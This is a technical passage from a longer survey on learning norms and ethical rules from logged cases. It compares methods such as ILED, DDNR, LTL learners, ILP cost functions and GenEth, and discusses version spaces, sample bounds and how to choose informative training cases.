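Suppose the templates fix everything except the number of days. The log contains three traces, each with an invoice on day 0. The customers paid on days 3, 5 and 9. The first two traces are labelled compliant, and the third is labelled a violation.

Deadlines of 5, 6, 7 and 8 days all fit the log. A four-day deadline would make the payment on day 5 late, and a nine-day deadline would make the payment on day 9 punctual. The four rules differ only on payments made on days 6, 7 and 8, for which the log contains no evidence. With the boundary that Shams and colleagues use, the deadlines that fit would be 6 to 9 days.

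The rules are equally long, so the learner needs a criterion other than length to choose between them. A five-day deadline would treat every payment later than the latest known compliant one as a violation, while an eight-day deadline would accept the uncertain payments on days 6 to 8. Further verdicts on payments from those days would narrow the range of possible deadlines, if someone can obtain them.

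Knowing the date of the violation would also help, because the program derives a violation on the due date, whereas the label on the third trace shows only that one occurred at some point. If the log recorded the violation on day 7, only the seven-day deadline would remain. This holds only if the recorded date is the date of the breach. If a clerk checked for overdue invoices every Monday, the recorded dates would depend on the day of the week as well as on the deadline.

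Without labels, the log records three payments but not whether each was on time. The learner then has no labels to explain, so the shortest hypothesis is the empty one, under which nobody has to pay. If the learner assumes that all three customers complied, any deadline of nine days or more fits. If it assumes only that customers mostly comply, it could choose a five-day deadline and treat the payment on day 9 as a breach, but the log doesn't show whether that payment was late or the deadline was longer.

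Later events can sometimes replace the labels. If the third customer received a demand for a late fee on day 8, the learner could use the last rule in the program to infer that a violation had occurred by then. Without such evidence, the learner has only examples of behaviour that it assumes to be acceptable. It then needs some criterion that favours stricter rules, because a rule that allows everything fits any set of such examples. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, mention learning from positive examples as a separate framework.

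### Learning from long logs in pieces

XHAIL processes all its examples together, which is impractical for a log that covers several years. ILED, which Nikos Katzouris, Alexander Artikis and Georgios Paliouras published in 2015, learns event-calculus rules from one section, or window, of the log at a time. It keeps a running hypothesis and, for each of its rules, a support set of very specific rules built from earlier examples, which the current rule must continue to cover.

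Dyoub and colleagues show how this procedure produced the chatbot's rules. ILED stores a specific rule about the first reply in the support set, including the condition that the reply lacks evidence. When the second window shows that the initial rule against all answers is too broad, ILED adds that condition to it. The revised rule still covers the first reply because the condition came from that reply.

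The third window of the printed run is puzzling. The new unethical reply exploits emotions and spreads a false belief, but the current rule does not cover it because the reply's description doesn't mention evidence. Dyoub and colleagues still list the hypothesis as unchanged, and a rule about false beliefs appears only in the fourth window. Their small experiment involves no deadlines, and they report no accuracy figures.

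Deadlines also cause a problem for this method. If the invoice is in one window and the due date is in a later one, the later window contains the violation but not the invoice that led to it. One option is to make the windows longer than any plausible deadline. Another is to carry open obligations from one window to the next, but the learner can do this only if it already has a rule that starts those obligations.

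Katzouris and his colleagues tested ILED on event recognition, using data from surveillance video and city transport, rather than on norms. Their online successor, OLED (2016), reads a stream of data once and uses a statistical bound to determine when it has processed enough examples to choose between candidate rules. They tested it on activity recognition too. These tests are easier than learning norms in one respect, because someone watching a video can mark when two people start and stop walking together, so the training data include the fluent itself. An observer cannot see an obligation in this way, so success on video does not show that the method could recover one from a list of payments.

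### How hard it is to find the deadline

*The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) studies a version of the problem without fluents. A trace is a sequence of states, and a conditional norm consists of a condition, a state that is obligatory or forbidden, and a deadline. The deadline is a property of states, such as "the vehicle has reached kilometre 7", not a number of days. A trace violates an obligation if the condition holds, the deadline then arrives, and the obligatory state has not occurred by then. The obligation is still met if that state occurs exactly at the deadline.

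Each trace has a label showing whether the behaviour served the objective of the whole system, such as avoiding collisions. The task is to find a norm that every bad trace violates and no good trace violates. Such a norm may not exist, as in Dell'Anna and colleagues' example of a good trace (s1, s2, s3) and a bad trace (s1, s1, s2, s3). Conditional norms cannot count repetitions, so the good trace violates every norm that the bad trace violates. The invoices would have the same problem if each state recorded only whether the customer had paid, because five days of waiting would be indistinguishable from nine. Each state would also have to record the number of days since the invoice.

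Finding a suitable norm is NP-complete even when one exists. This means that a proposed norm is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof encodes 3SAT as a set of traces. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each with three parts, such as "x1 or not x2 or x3".

In the proof for prohibitions, a few short traces force the learner to use state s as the condition and state t as the forbidden state, so only the deadline remains open. Each variable has two states, u for true and v for false, and the learner chooses which of them count as deadlines. The clause above becomes the good trace (s, u1, v2, u3, t). This trace must not violate the norm, so at least one of its three middle states has to be a deadline. Additional traces ensure that exactly one of each variable's two states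 is a deadline. Finding deadlines that fit all the traces therefore solves the puzzle.

The same difficulty affects revising an existing norm with as few changes as possible, because revision with a high limit on the number of changes amounts to learning from scratch. But these results concern the hardest cases, in which any set of states may serve as the deadline. If the templates only allow deadlines that are a number of days after the invoice, the learner can try each number in turn.

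### Revising a prohibition from labelled journeys

Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, accept an imperfect norm in exchange for a faster search. Their method, DDNR (Data-Driven Norm Revision), starts from an existing prohibition and looks for a more accurate one. In their example, a car that enters kilometre 2 of a highway must not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches kilometre 7. DDNR can change each part of such a norm in either direction:

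| Part of the norm | A change that forbids less | A change that forbids more |
|---|---|---|
| Condition: a car reaches km 2 | Apply it only from km 4 | Apply it to trucks as well |
| Forbidden state: above 70 km/h | Forbid only speeds above 90 km/h | Forbid speeds above 50 km/h |
| Deadline: km 7 | End it at km 5 | End it at km 9 |

DDNR bases these changes on the recorded states. To raise a speed limit, for instance, it uses the speeds of vehicles that violated the current one. It then combines the changes and selects the norm with the highest accuracy, which is the share of traces where the norm's classification matches the label.

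Limiting the number of combinations keeps the running time polynomial, but it can exclude the best norm. The experiments used at most eight values of each kind, chosen for being closest to the current norm. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe a speed limit of 10 km/h that DDNR could raise only to about 24 km/h, even if journeys at 30 km/h would be acceptable. Revising the norm repeatedly did not improve accuracy in their experiments.

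Small differences in the definition of a deadline also affect which acts count as violations. Under the 2021 definition, a deadline prevents a violation only if it falls strictly between the condition and the forbidden act. A car at kilometre 8 has passed kilometre 2, so the condition still holds, and speeding there would count as a violation although the norm should have expired. The 2022 definition avoids this by also counting a deadline that holds at the moment of the act.

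To test DDNR, Dell'Anna and colleagues ran 100 simulations of a ten-kilometre highway, each with a randomly chosen speed norm and 1,500 vehicles. A quarter of the drivers ignored the norm. The researchers labelled a journey good if the vehicle's peak CO2 emissions stayed below 100 grams per second and the trip took less than 450 seconds, and they gave DDNR the labels but not these criteria.

| Norm | Average accuracy |
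|---|---|
| Original | 54% |
| Revised to forbid less | 56% |
| Revised to forbid more | 75% |
| Revised in either direction | 78% |
| Random choice among revisions in either direction | 51% |

The poor result for random choices shows that the improvement comes from selecting by accuracy, since many of the candidates are no better than the original. When DDNR learned from three quarters of the journeys, the revised norms also reached 78% on the remaining quarter. On journeys from a new simulation with no norm in force, they reached only 59%, compared with 50% for the original norms. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Abstract)*, a later summary of this work by Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, reports average improvements of about 30% on the given journeys and 13% on unseen ones. The average improvements for a single norm revised in either direction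 are lower, at 24 and 9 percentage points.

Even these gains are hard to interpret. A norm that forbids everything classifies every bad journey correctly, so it is very accurate when almost all journeys are bad. This was the case in some simulations, where up to 89% of journeys were bad ones that the original norm allowed. Some of the largest improvements may therefore come from norms that forbid nearly all traffic. Comparing DDNR's results with those of two trivial norms, one that forbids everything and one that forbids nothing, would have shown how much DDNR adds.

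Dell'Anna and colleagues describe how a simulation can produce only bad journeys that comply with the norm. If a very low speed limit causes a traffic jam, every driver may obey the limit and still have a bad journey. DDNR can then only make the norm stricter, although the right response may be to raise the limit. The norm in force influences the behaviour in the log, and a revised norm would influence future behaviour. The experiments tested how well the revised norms classify recorded journeys, but not whether putting them into force would reduce emissions.

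Dell'Anna and colleagues also ran simulations in which they revised two norms together, one on speed and one on keeping a safe distance. Joint accuracy rose from 47% to 68%, but this measure counts a journey labelled bad as fully correct only if the driver violated both norms. If the driver was speeding but kept a safe distance, the journey counts as only half correct. This standard is odd, because breaking one rule is normally enough to make a journey bad. The 2021 paper uses the more natural standard that a bad trace must violate at least one norm.

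Corapi and colleagues relied on a designer's use cases, but DDNR needs only a verdict on each result. This is useful if the designer knows what the system should achieve but not which norm would achieve it. DDNR is less suitable for discovering an existing norm. For example, if a firm labelled its customers' traces by whether the firm ran short of cash that month, DDNR would search for the payment deadline that best predicts the shortages, which could differ from the deadline in the contract.

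DDNR also supports only prohibitions, although Dell'Anna and colleagues expect extending it to obligations to be straightforward. The norm about invoices can be restated as a prohibition on leaving an invoice unpaid after seven days, so the deadline becomes the condition of the prohibition.

### Temporal-logic formulas in place of obligations

Other researchers learn formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences of events directly. Its operators include G ("always"), F ("eventually") and X ("at the next step"). The norm that a customer must pay an invoice within two days looks like this:

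```
G(invoice -> (pay or X(pay or X pay)))
```

This formula connects invoices directly to payments, so the learner has no hidden obligation fluent to infer. However, it does not represent the obligations in force on a given day, which an agent would need to plan its payments.

LTL learners often search for the smallest formula that fits the traces. When a formula counts days in this way, each extra day requires another X, so a five-day deadline has a smaller formula than an eight-day one. The four deadlines that tied in the event-calculus program therefore no longer tie, and the learner selects the strictest. This choice results from the notation and is unrelated to what the customers owed.

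Roy and colleagues also limit how deeply operators can be nested, because people find formulas with more than three levels hard to read. With a limit of three, the learner could not count even five days step by step. The designer would have to add the deadline to the vocabulary by hand, as an event such as "the payment period ends".

Their own method learns formulas about probabilities. In their office example, a good strategy must have at least a 90% chance of fetching coffee and taking it to the office, and at least a 90% chance of avoiding the decoration. A norm of this kind could allow occasional late payments by a customer who usually pays on time. The learner needs a complete probabilistic model of each strategy, labelled good or bad, which an ordinary log does not contain.

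*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) presents a method for learning formulas from logs with recording errors, assuming that each trace contains at most k wrong entries. For each recorded trace, the method considers every trace that differs from it in at most k entries, and the formula has to fit at least one of them. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes report that their method recovers formulas closer to the true ones than existing methods do.

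This tolerance removes almost all the information about the deadline from the invoice traces. Suppose k is 1, so the method allows one error per trace. Adding an unrecorded payment on day 1 makes each of the two compliant traces fit any deadline of one day or more. Deleting the payment on day 9 makes the third, non-compliant trace violate any deadline. Every deadline therefore fits all three traces. More traces with one invoice each would not help, because the method allows a separate error in each.

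## Why many rules fit the same cases, and how the learner chooses

Four payment deadlines fitted the same log of invoices, so the learner needed something beyond the log to choose between them. Tom Mitchell used the term "version space" for all the hypotheses within the language bias that fit the examples seen so far. *Logical settings for concept learning from incomplete examples in First Order Logic* explains that, when the examples contain no errors, a new example can remove hypotheses from the version space but never add any. The rule that the learner returns can still change completely from one case to the next.

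### Four rules for five slogans

In the slogan task of Dyoub and colleagues, every unethical answer was both a sensitive slogan and irrelevant, and every acceptable answer was neither. These hypotheses all fit:

```
sensitive:   unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V).
irrelevant:  unethical(V) :- not_relevant(V).
both:        unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not_relevant(V).
either:      unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V).
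             unethical(V) :- not_relevant(V).
```

They differ only on two kinds of answer that the data do not contain:

| Kind of answer | Verdict in the data | "sensitive" | "irrelevant" | "both" | "either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive and irrelevant | unethical | unethical | unethical | unethical | unethical |
| Neither | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
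| Sensitive but relevant | none | unethical | acceptable | acceptable | unethical |
| Irrelevant but not sensitive | none | acceptable | unethical | acceptable | unethical |

The templates can express all 16 ways to classify the four kinds of answer. Only four of these classifications fit the five examples. Any other hypothesis that fits is a longer way of writing one of them.

Dyoub and colleagues published the rule "both", but they would have needed two more examples to support it. The first is the slogan "environmentally friendly" given in reply to a customer who asked about the environment. If the manager accepts this reply, "sensitive" and "either" are ruled out. The second is an irrelevant remark that is not a sensitive slogan, such as telling a customer who asked about the price that the box is blue. If the manager accepts that too, only "both" remains.

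The learner's stated preference does not lead to the published rule either. Dyoub and colleagues explain that XHAIL prefers hypotheses with fewer literals (conditions and heads), but the rules "sensitive" and "irrelevant" each have fewer literals than the published rule, "both". The published rule may well be the norm they wanted, but their examples don't favour it over its three rivals.

Mitchell's method avoids listing the whole version space. *Universal Imitation Games* (2024) describes it as keeping only the most specific and the most general hypotheses that fit the data. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) states that every other consistent hypothesis lies between these boundaries. In the slogan task, "both" is the most specific hypothesis and "either" is the most general. An answer that is unethical under "both" is unethical under every rule that fits, and one that is acceptable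 under "either" is acceptable under every such rule. For any other answer, these two rules disagree, and the judged cases don't determine which is right. A learner that kept both boundaries could report this to the manager, whereas XHAIL and GenEth return one hypothesis without indicating that others fit.

### Which rule each preference selects

A learner that returns one hypothesis needs a preference among those that fit, and the same five verdicts can lead to any of the four norms depending on that preference. Preferring the fewest literals leaves a tie between "sensitive" and "irrelevant". Preferring the most general rule, as GenEth does, selects "either", and preferring the most specific one selects "both". Searching for the program nearest to a draft, as Corapi and colleagues do, also selects "both" if the draft contained both conditions.

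Many ILP systems combine length with accuracy, but this does not help to choose among the four slogan rules, because none of them misclassifies any examples. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) first minimises the number of misclassified examples and then the number of literals. Popper minimises the sum of the two, and *HyDI* (2026) extends that sum with separate weights for wrongly included and wrongly excluded examples. For the slogan rules, all these functions reduce to counting literals. Cropper and Dumančić describe Aleph's default function, which subtracts the number of negative examples covered from the number of positive ones and gives all four rules a score of 3. Hocquette and Cropper (2025) compared seven standard cost functions on more than 20 domains in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, and still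 regard choosing a suitable one as a key question.

In FastLAS, the user decides. The user writes a small program that assigns a cost to each candidate rule, and FastLAS returns the cheapest hypothesis that fits. D'Asaro (2026), in *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial*, gives an example with two requests for access to a resource. A manager with high clearance received access, and a staff member with low clearance did not. The cost program is:

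```
penalty(1, head)             :- in_head(X).
penalty(1, body(X))          :- in_body(X).
penalty(1, prefer_clearance) :- in_body(subject_role(V)).
```

The lines for `head` and `body(X)` add one penalty point per literal. With these alone, "accept managers" and "accept people with high clearance" both have a penalty of 2, and FastLAS returned the rule about managers. The last line adds an extra point to any rule that mentions a role. When D'Asaro added it, FastLAS returned the rule about clearance. As a result, a staff member with high clearance gains access and a manager with low clearance loses it, although the log is the same.

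If the user writes no cost program, FastLAS has nothing to minimise, and D'Asaro warns against relying on whichever hypothesis it returns. Even with a cost program, rules can still tie. In his larger runs, FastLAS chose differently among the tied rules from one run to the next, so an organisation could get two different policies from the same judgments and cost program.

### Broad prohibitions and lax permissions

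A rule with fewer conditions applies to more cases. A short prohibition may therefore forbid acceptable conduct, and a short permission may allow too much. For example, a prohibition whose only condition is "sensitive" would forbid an honest answer about the environment. A preference for short rules can thus make a code of conduct too strict or too lax, depending on which kind of rule the designer chose to learn.

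Law, Russo and colleagues built FastLAS with this problem in mind. They argue that wrongly allowing access to a resource can be far more dangerous than wrongly denying it, but that wrongly denying it can be the greater danger when people need the resource urgently. They tested several cost functions on access requests from a project-management system. In one version, FastLAS learned when to accept a request and refused all others. In the other, it learned when to reject a request and accepted all others.

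The table compares the usual preference for few literals with a function that rewards the learner for every useful rule it adds. Recall is the share of legitimate requests that the policy grants. Precision is the share of granted requests that were legitimate.

| Rules learned | Preference | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to accept | Fewest literals | 0.905 | 0.951 |
| When to accept | Most rules | 0.991 | 0.917 |
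| When to reject | Fewest literals | 0.974 | 0.935 |
| When to reject | Most rules | 0.966 | 0.965 |

Extra rules for accepting requests made the policy more permissive, and extra rules for rejecting them made it stricter. When the learner preferred rules with few literals, the policy that accepted by default granted more of the legitimate requests, but with lower precision.

These figures are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of the quality of the policies. D'Asaro reports that the first training set contains 409 granted requests and 40 refused ones. If the test requests have a similar mix, a policy that grants everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.91. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.95, higher than the 0.928 of the policy learned with few literals for accepting requests.

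Law and colleagues also wrote a cost function for the opposite purpose, to penalise permissive rules. If a rule would admit n users, of whom k have had a request granted, its cost is 1 + n/√k. A rule that admits 100 users, 25 of them with grants, has a cost of 21, while a rule that admits 30 users, 9 of them with grants, has a cost of 11. On four resources from a log of Amazon access requests, this function scored better than the others on a measure that counts admitting anyone who never asked as an error. Law and colleagues do not claim that the measure is legitimate. In a code of conduct, the equivalent assumption would be that anything nobody has yet tried is forbidden.

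Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length*, favour general rules because they think a learner should not draw overly specific conclusions from little data. Their method measures the length of a hypothesis in bits, and a predicate takes fewer bits the more often it occurs in the background facts. A predicate in 4 of 16 facts takes −log₂(4/16), or 2 bits, and one in 8 of 16 takes 1 bit. Law and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, drawing general conclusions from little data. Which policy is cautious depends on which error does more harm, and that can't be learned from the cases.

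The method of Sharma and colleagues also counts the bits needed to pick out the observed examples from everything the rule covers, which matters when records of conduct contain no violations. Suppose a log shows acceptable payments on days 1, 3 and 5. A rule that permits payment up to day 5 covers six days (0 to 5), from which there are 20 ways to choose three, so picking out the examples takes log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. A rule that permits payment on any of 31 days allows 4,495 choices and needs 12.1 bits. The stricter rule needs almost 8 fewer bits, so the learner can prefer it even if it requires an extra condition. However, the calculation assumes that customers are equally likely to pay on any permitted day. If they tend to pay early, the learned deadline will be too strict.

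### GenEth's driving principle on a new case

GenEth's preference for general principles has an effect that its six driving cases conceal. Suppose a person steps into the road. Action A keeps the car exactly in its lane and hits the person, while action B lets the car drift slightly over the line and misses. Let A be better by 1 on lane-keeping and worse by 4 on preventing harm, with no difference on the other duties. Two disjuncts of the learned principle decide the matter:

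```
A compared with B:  Δlane =  1, Δharm = -4   satisfies  Δlane >= 1
B compared with A:  Δlane = -1, Δharm =  4   satisfies  Δharm >= 1
```

Under the principle, each action is preferable to the other, so the conflict between them is unresolved. The same happens whenever one action is better on lane-keeping and the other is better on preventing harm, whatever the amounts, as long as the other duties are equal.

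GenEth raises its lower bounds only until no negative example satisfies the principle. In the six negative examples, the differentials for lane-keeping are 0, −2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and those for preventing harm are 0, 0, −2, −4, 0 and −2. None is positive, so a bound of 1 on either duty excludes all six, and GenEth doesn't need to add anything else to that disjunct. The drive to the hospital made GenEth add an exception for harm to the disjunct about speeding, but no training case involved a conflict between lane-keeping and preventing harm.

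According to Anderson and Anderson, if a principle holds for every pair of actions, then all actions are equally preferable under it. By the same reading, A and B are tied, so the car may choose either, including the one that hits the person.

The reading also causes trouble when a system has to rank several actions. Anderson and Anderson intend to rank them with a transitive preference relation, but under this reading the relation is not transitive. Suppose actions P, Q and R score (0,−1), (−1,1) and (0,2) on the duties of lane-keeping and preventing harm. P is preferable to Q because it is better on lane-keeping. Q is preferable to R because it is only 1 worse on each duty, which the principle's last disjunct allows. But P is not preferable to R, because it is 3 worse on preventing harm. A ranking can therefore depend on the order in which the system compares the actions.

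If an ethicist judged the pedestrian case and preferred B, GenEth could exclude the new negative example by adding `Δharm >= -3` to the disjunct about lanes. The contradiction would remain wherever the harm differed by 1 to 3. The published run has a similar partial fix in another disjunct, where the harm bound was −3 after four cases and −1 after all six. A verdict on a milder harm would have worked better, because a bound that excludes a difference of 2 also excludes every larger one.

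Anderson and Anderson call the principle's verdicts on new cases provisional and expect further cases to refine it. They also count its broad coverage as a strength, reporting that a decision tree learned from the same cases covers fewer cases outside the training set. But in the pedestrian example, broad coverage is the problem. The most specific alternative would use each positive example's own differentials as the bounds of a disjunct, and it would favour neither A nor B. The car would still have no instruction, but the result would show that the training cases do not cover the situation. A designer who keeps the general principle can get the same warning by testing every pair of actions in both directions.

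### How many random cases would be enough

With enough cases, the choice among the rules that fit matters less, and learning theory provides a standard bound on how many are enough. Suppose a hypothesis gives the wrong verdict on more than a fraction ε of all cases. It fits one random case with a probability below 1 − ε, and m independent random cases with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the language bias allows |H| hypotheses, the chance that at least one bad hypothesis fits all m cases is at most |H|e^(−εm). To keep this chance at or below δ, the learner needs

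```
m >= (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε
```

For 1,000 hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is (6.91 + 3.00)/0.1, or just over 99, so 100 random cases are enough. With at least 95% probability, every hypothesis in the version space is then wrong on at most 10% of cases. This guarantee therefore holds whichever of them the learner chooses.

The number of cases the learner needs grows slowly with the number of hypotheses, so a million hypotheses require only 169 cases. But norms often consist of several rules. If the templates allow 1,000 rules and a hypothesis can be any set of them, there are 2^1000 hypotheses, and the learner needs 6,962 cases.

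The slogan task falls well short of this. With 16 hypotheses, five cases and the same δ, the bound gives an ε of 1.15. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing even if the five answers were a random sample.

The five slogans were not a random sample, and neither were the driving cases. The bound assumes that the training cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as the cases the rule will later face. It therefore doesn't apply to hand-picked cases, and a rule that fits many of them may still be inaccurate. Three of the five slogans share one description, and the other two share another. A designer could add 95 more slogans with these two descriptions, and all four rules would still fit. The absence of other kinds from a random sample of 100 would suggest that they are rare, but their absence from a designer's list may mean only that the designer didn't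 think of them.

Choosing cases by hand can also be far more efficient than sampling, as the two missing slogan cases show, but the bound cannot measure how good hand-picked cases are as evidence.

Even where the bound applies, it counts all errors equally. If one driving situation in fifty endangers a person, a principle that is wrong in all of those situations and no others has an error rate of 2%. That is well within the 10% target, but the principle is too dangerous to use for driving.

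### Do moral rules have to be simple?

The bound helps explain why simplicity protects against overfitting, which means fitting accidental features of the training cases. There are fewer short rules than long ones, so it is less likely that one of them fits by luck. With 20 possible conditions, there are 20 rules with one condition, 190 with two and 1,140 with three. A learner limited to one condition needs 60 random cases for the guarantee above, while one that may use up to three needs 103.

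When D'Asaro reran the project-management experiment and required FastLAS to account for every request, it returned about 55 rules, some of which applied to a single named user. When he let it leave requests unexplained for a penalty of one point each, it returned about nine, and the average F1 score on held-out requests rose from 0.929 to 0.974. However, a written policy had generated the log, so there was a compact set of rules to find, and moral judgments may not come from any such set.

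The counting argument also rewards small sets of hypotheses rather than short rules. If a designer named 20 long rules before seeing any cases, the guarantee would be the same as for the 20 shortest. And length depends on the vocabulary. Suppose the designer of the slogan task adds a template for `misleading` and this background rule:

```
misleading(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not_relevant(V).
```

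The published norm then becomes `unethical(V) :- misleading(V)`, which is as short as the shortest alternatives. A learner that prefers simple norms is therefore partly favoring those that are easy to state in the designer's vocabulary.

Moral particularists object, more fundamentally, that a consideration that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. In an example by the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, you borrow a book from someone and then discover that they stole it from the library. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but Dancy argues that here it is no reason at all. If reasons work like this, we have no grounds to expect a short rule to capture them. GenEth's principles are especially vulnerable to this objection because they never allow a better score on a duty to count against an action.

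Dyoub and colleagues think that logic with exceptions can connect general principles to particular cases. They cite Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's work on lying, in which a default rule forbids lying except where telling the truth would violate another duty. A rule about borrowed books can handle Dancy's example in the same way, by including the condition `not stolen(B)`.

A particularist can accept this rule and deny that the list of exceptions ever ends. The lender may have died, or may want the book to hurt someone. A learner that prefers short rules adds an exception only after a case requires it, so it will get the first case of each new kind wrong. If almost every case requires its own exception, the learned rule is little more than a list of verdicts.

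Generalists can reply that people learn from a limited number of examples and often agree about new situations, which would be surprising if no pattern connected the cases. Particularists answer that the pattern need not be a short rule. For example, people agree about whose face is in a photograph, though few could write down how they recognize it.

Another defence of simplicity does not depend on how moral reasons work. Employees have to remember a code of conduct and apply it during a conversation, so a simple rule that is occasionally wrong may serve them better than an accurate one that nobody can follow. This is a good reason to adopt a simple rule, but it is not evidence that the people who judged the cases were following one.

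The dispute can be partly tested. If a learner keeps needing new exceptions at a steady rate as judged cases accumulate, the particularists' expectation looks right, at least for that vocabulary, whereas if new exceptions become rare, the generalists' expectation looks right. Five slogans and six driving cases are far too few to show either pattern.

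## Choosing and generating the training cases

Two more slogans would have shown which of the four rules the manager was following. A case is informative when the rules that still fit classify it differently, because either verdict eliminates some of them.

### Eight rules and three questions

Suppose a firm forbids some disclosures of client data without consent, but the designer doesn't know whether the recipient, the kind of data and the channel matter:

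```
violation(A) :- discloses(A), not consented(A),
                external(A), sensitive(A), unencrypted(A).
```

Keeping or dropping each of the last three conditions gives eight candidate rules. A compliance officer has already judged an act that meets every condition to be a violation, which fits all eight. The designer then asks about three more disclosures without consent:

| Disclosure | If it is a violation | If it is not |
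|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data, unencrypted, to a colleague | Drop `external` | Keep `external` |
| Trivial data, unencrypted, to an outsider | Drop `sensitive` | Keep `sensitive` |
| Sensitive data, encrypted, to an outsider | Drop `unencrypted` | Keep `unencrypted` |

Each answer halves the number of remaining rules, so three answers leave exactly one. Identifying the rule from random cases takes longer. If each condition held in half of all disclosures, independently of the others, each kind of act in the table would make up one eighth of them. When the correct rule contains all three conditions, only these three kinds of act can eliminate the rules closest to it, and a designer would need about 15 random disclosures on average to see all three.

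No method can always separate eight rules with fewer than three yes-or-no answers, because two answers can form only four patterns. By the same reasoning, the 2^1000 sets of rules in the earlier calculation would need at least 1,000 answers, however well someone chose the cases.

Some sets of eight rules need more than three questions. Suppose the norm has exactly one exemption, for one of eight kinds of recipient, such as courts, auditors or doctors. If each disclosure has a single recipient, a verdict of "violation" eliminates only one rule. The designer needs seven questions in the worst case, and 4.4 on average if the eight rules are equally likely. Three questions would again be enough if the possible exemptions were circumstances that can occur together, such as an emergency and a court order. One act could then combine four of them, but the officer would have to judge a very contrived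 act.

Efficient questions also make mistakes hard to notice. Every pattern of answers to the three questions fits one of the eight rules, so the learner returns a rule that fits the officer's answers even if she misreads a description or her actual norm depends on something none of the rules mentions. Comparing the rule's predictions with her verdicts on further cases can expose such errors.

### Near misses, boundary cases and conflicts

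The three disclosures in the table are near misses: each differs in one feature from a case with a known verdict. If the two verdicts differ, every rule that ignores the feature is wrong, because it would treat both cases alike. If the verdicts agree, the feature makes no difference in that setting, but it may in another. For example, the recipient could be irrelevant for medical records but matter for a postal address. Near misses also eliminate coincidental rules, such as the one against replies sent before noon.

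Boundary cases determine the numerical thresholds in a rule. If the payment deadline is somewhere between one and eight days, a verdict on a payment made on day 5 leaves four possibilities, and two more verdicts can leave one. A payment on day 30 would eliminate none of them. An extreme case can still be informative if it receives the less expected verdict. In MedEthEx, the ethicists accepted an extreme case of religious refusal, which settled all the milder refusals. Had they rejected it, the milder ones would have remained open.

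A case in which two duties conflict shows which one prevails, at least when they are satisfied or violated to the degrees in that case. When one action is better on every duty where the two actions differ, the verdict doesn't show how the duties compare. GenEth's driving principle has five duties, so ten pairs could conflict. Only five pairs do in the six training cases, and four of these involve the driver's autonomy. No case has a conflict between preventing a collision and staying in lane, although swerving across a line to avoid an obstacle is an obvious dilemma for a car.

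### Asking where the revisions disagree

The designer of the file-sharing institution had to choose among revised programs that all satisfied the same use case. In *Handling Change in Normative Specifications*, Athakravi, Corapi and colleagues (2012) proposed choosing by asking about outcomes instead of comparing the text of the rules.

Their method looks for relevant literals, which are possible outcomes, such as "Bob commits a violation at step 6", that would refute some of the revisions but not all. Each outcome receives a score of min(n, m), where n is the number of revisions it refutes if true and m the number it refutes if false. Taking the minimum favours outcomes that are useful to ask about whatever the answer. A revision that an outcome refutes only in combination with another outcome counts as half. The designer states whether the outcome with the highest score should occur, the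 system discards the refuted revisions, and the process repeats until no relevant outcome is left.

To find these outcomes, the system translates each revision into rules that state when it fails. For the correct rule about downloads, the translation looks like this:

```
-hyp(1) :- occurred(download(X,Y,B),T), holdsat(hasblock(Y,B),T),
           not occurred(myDownload(X,B),T).
```

Revision 1 fails if X requests a block from someone who holds it and no download takes place. A solver generates combinations of outcomes in which at least one revision fails. The system then compares the combinations in which a given revision fails with those in which it does not, and keeps the smallest differences.

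In the longer version of the paper, Athakravi, Corapi and colleagues (2013) report that the learner produced 41 revisions for the file-sharing use case. Separating that many can take at least six yes-or-no questions. They examined four, which differ only in what counts as a download:

1. An agent downloads a block by requesting it from someone who holds it.
2. In addition, when any agent commits a violation, everyone downloads every block that agent holds.
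3. An agent downloads a block by requesting it from anyone, whether or not they hold it.
4. As in revision 1, but an agent who commits a violation also downloads every block that anyone holds.

The highest-scoring outcomes were violations by Bob at step 6, when Alice commits the one violation the designer expects. According to Athakravi and colleagues, revisions 2 and 4 both fail if Bob commits no violation. The designer would presumably say that Bob commits none, since he requested nothing at that step.

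Working out what each revision implies gives a different ranking. Alice's expected violation is for block x4, and the question is which further violations occur at step 6:

| Further violation at step 6 | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, for block x1 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Bob, for block x1 | no | yes | no | no |

Revision 4 adds downloads only for the agent who commits a violation, so it adds none for Bob, and a "no" answer about Bob should not refute it. A question about Alice splits the four revisions evenly, so either answer rules out two of them. The published method scores that question 0 because its translation never counts a revision's failure to derive an outcome against it. A designer could avoid both problems by running all the revised programs on the trace and comparing their outcomes, which would take little compute for a complete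 trace.

The method found no outcome that separates revisions 1 and 3, and Athakravi and colleagues suggest extending the trace. A near miss would be enough to separate them, such as Alice sending her last request to Charlie, who does not hold x4. Revision 1 would then derive no download, while revision 3 would derive a download and a violation. The method can't generate this case because its questions cover only outcomes within the given trace.

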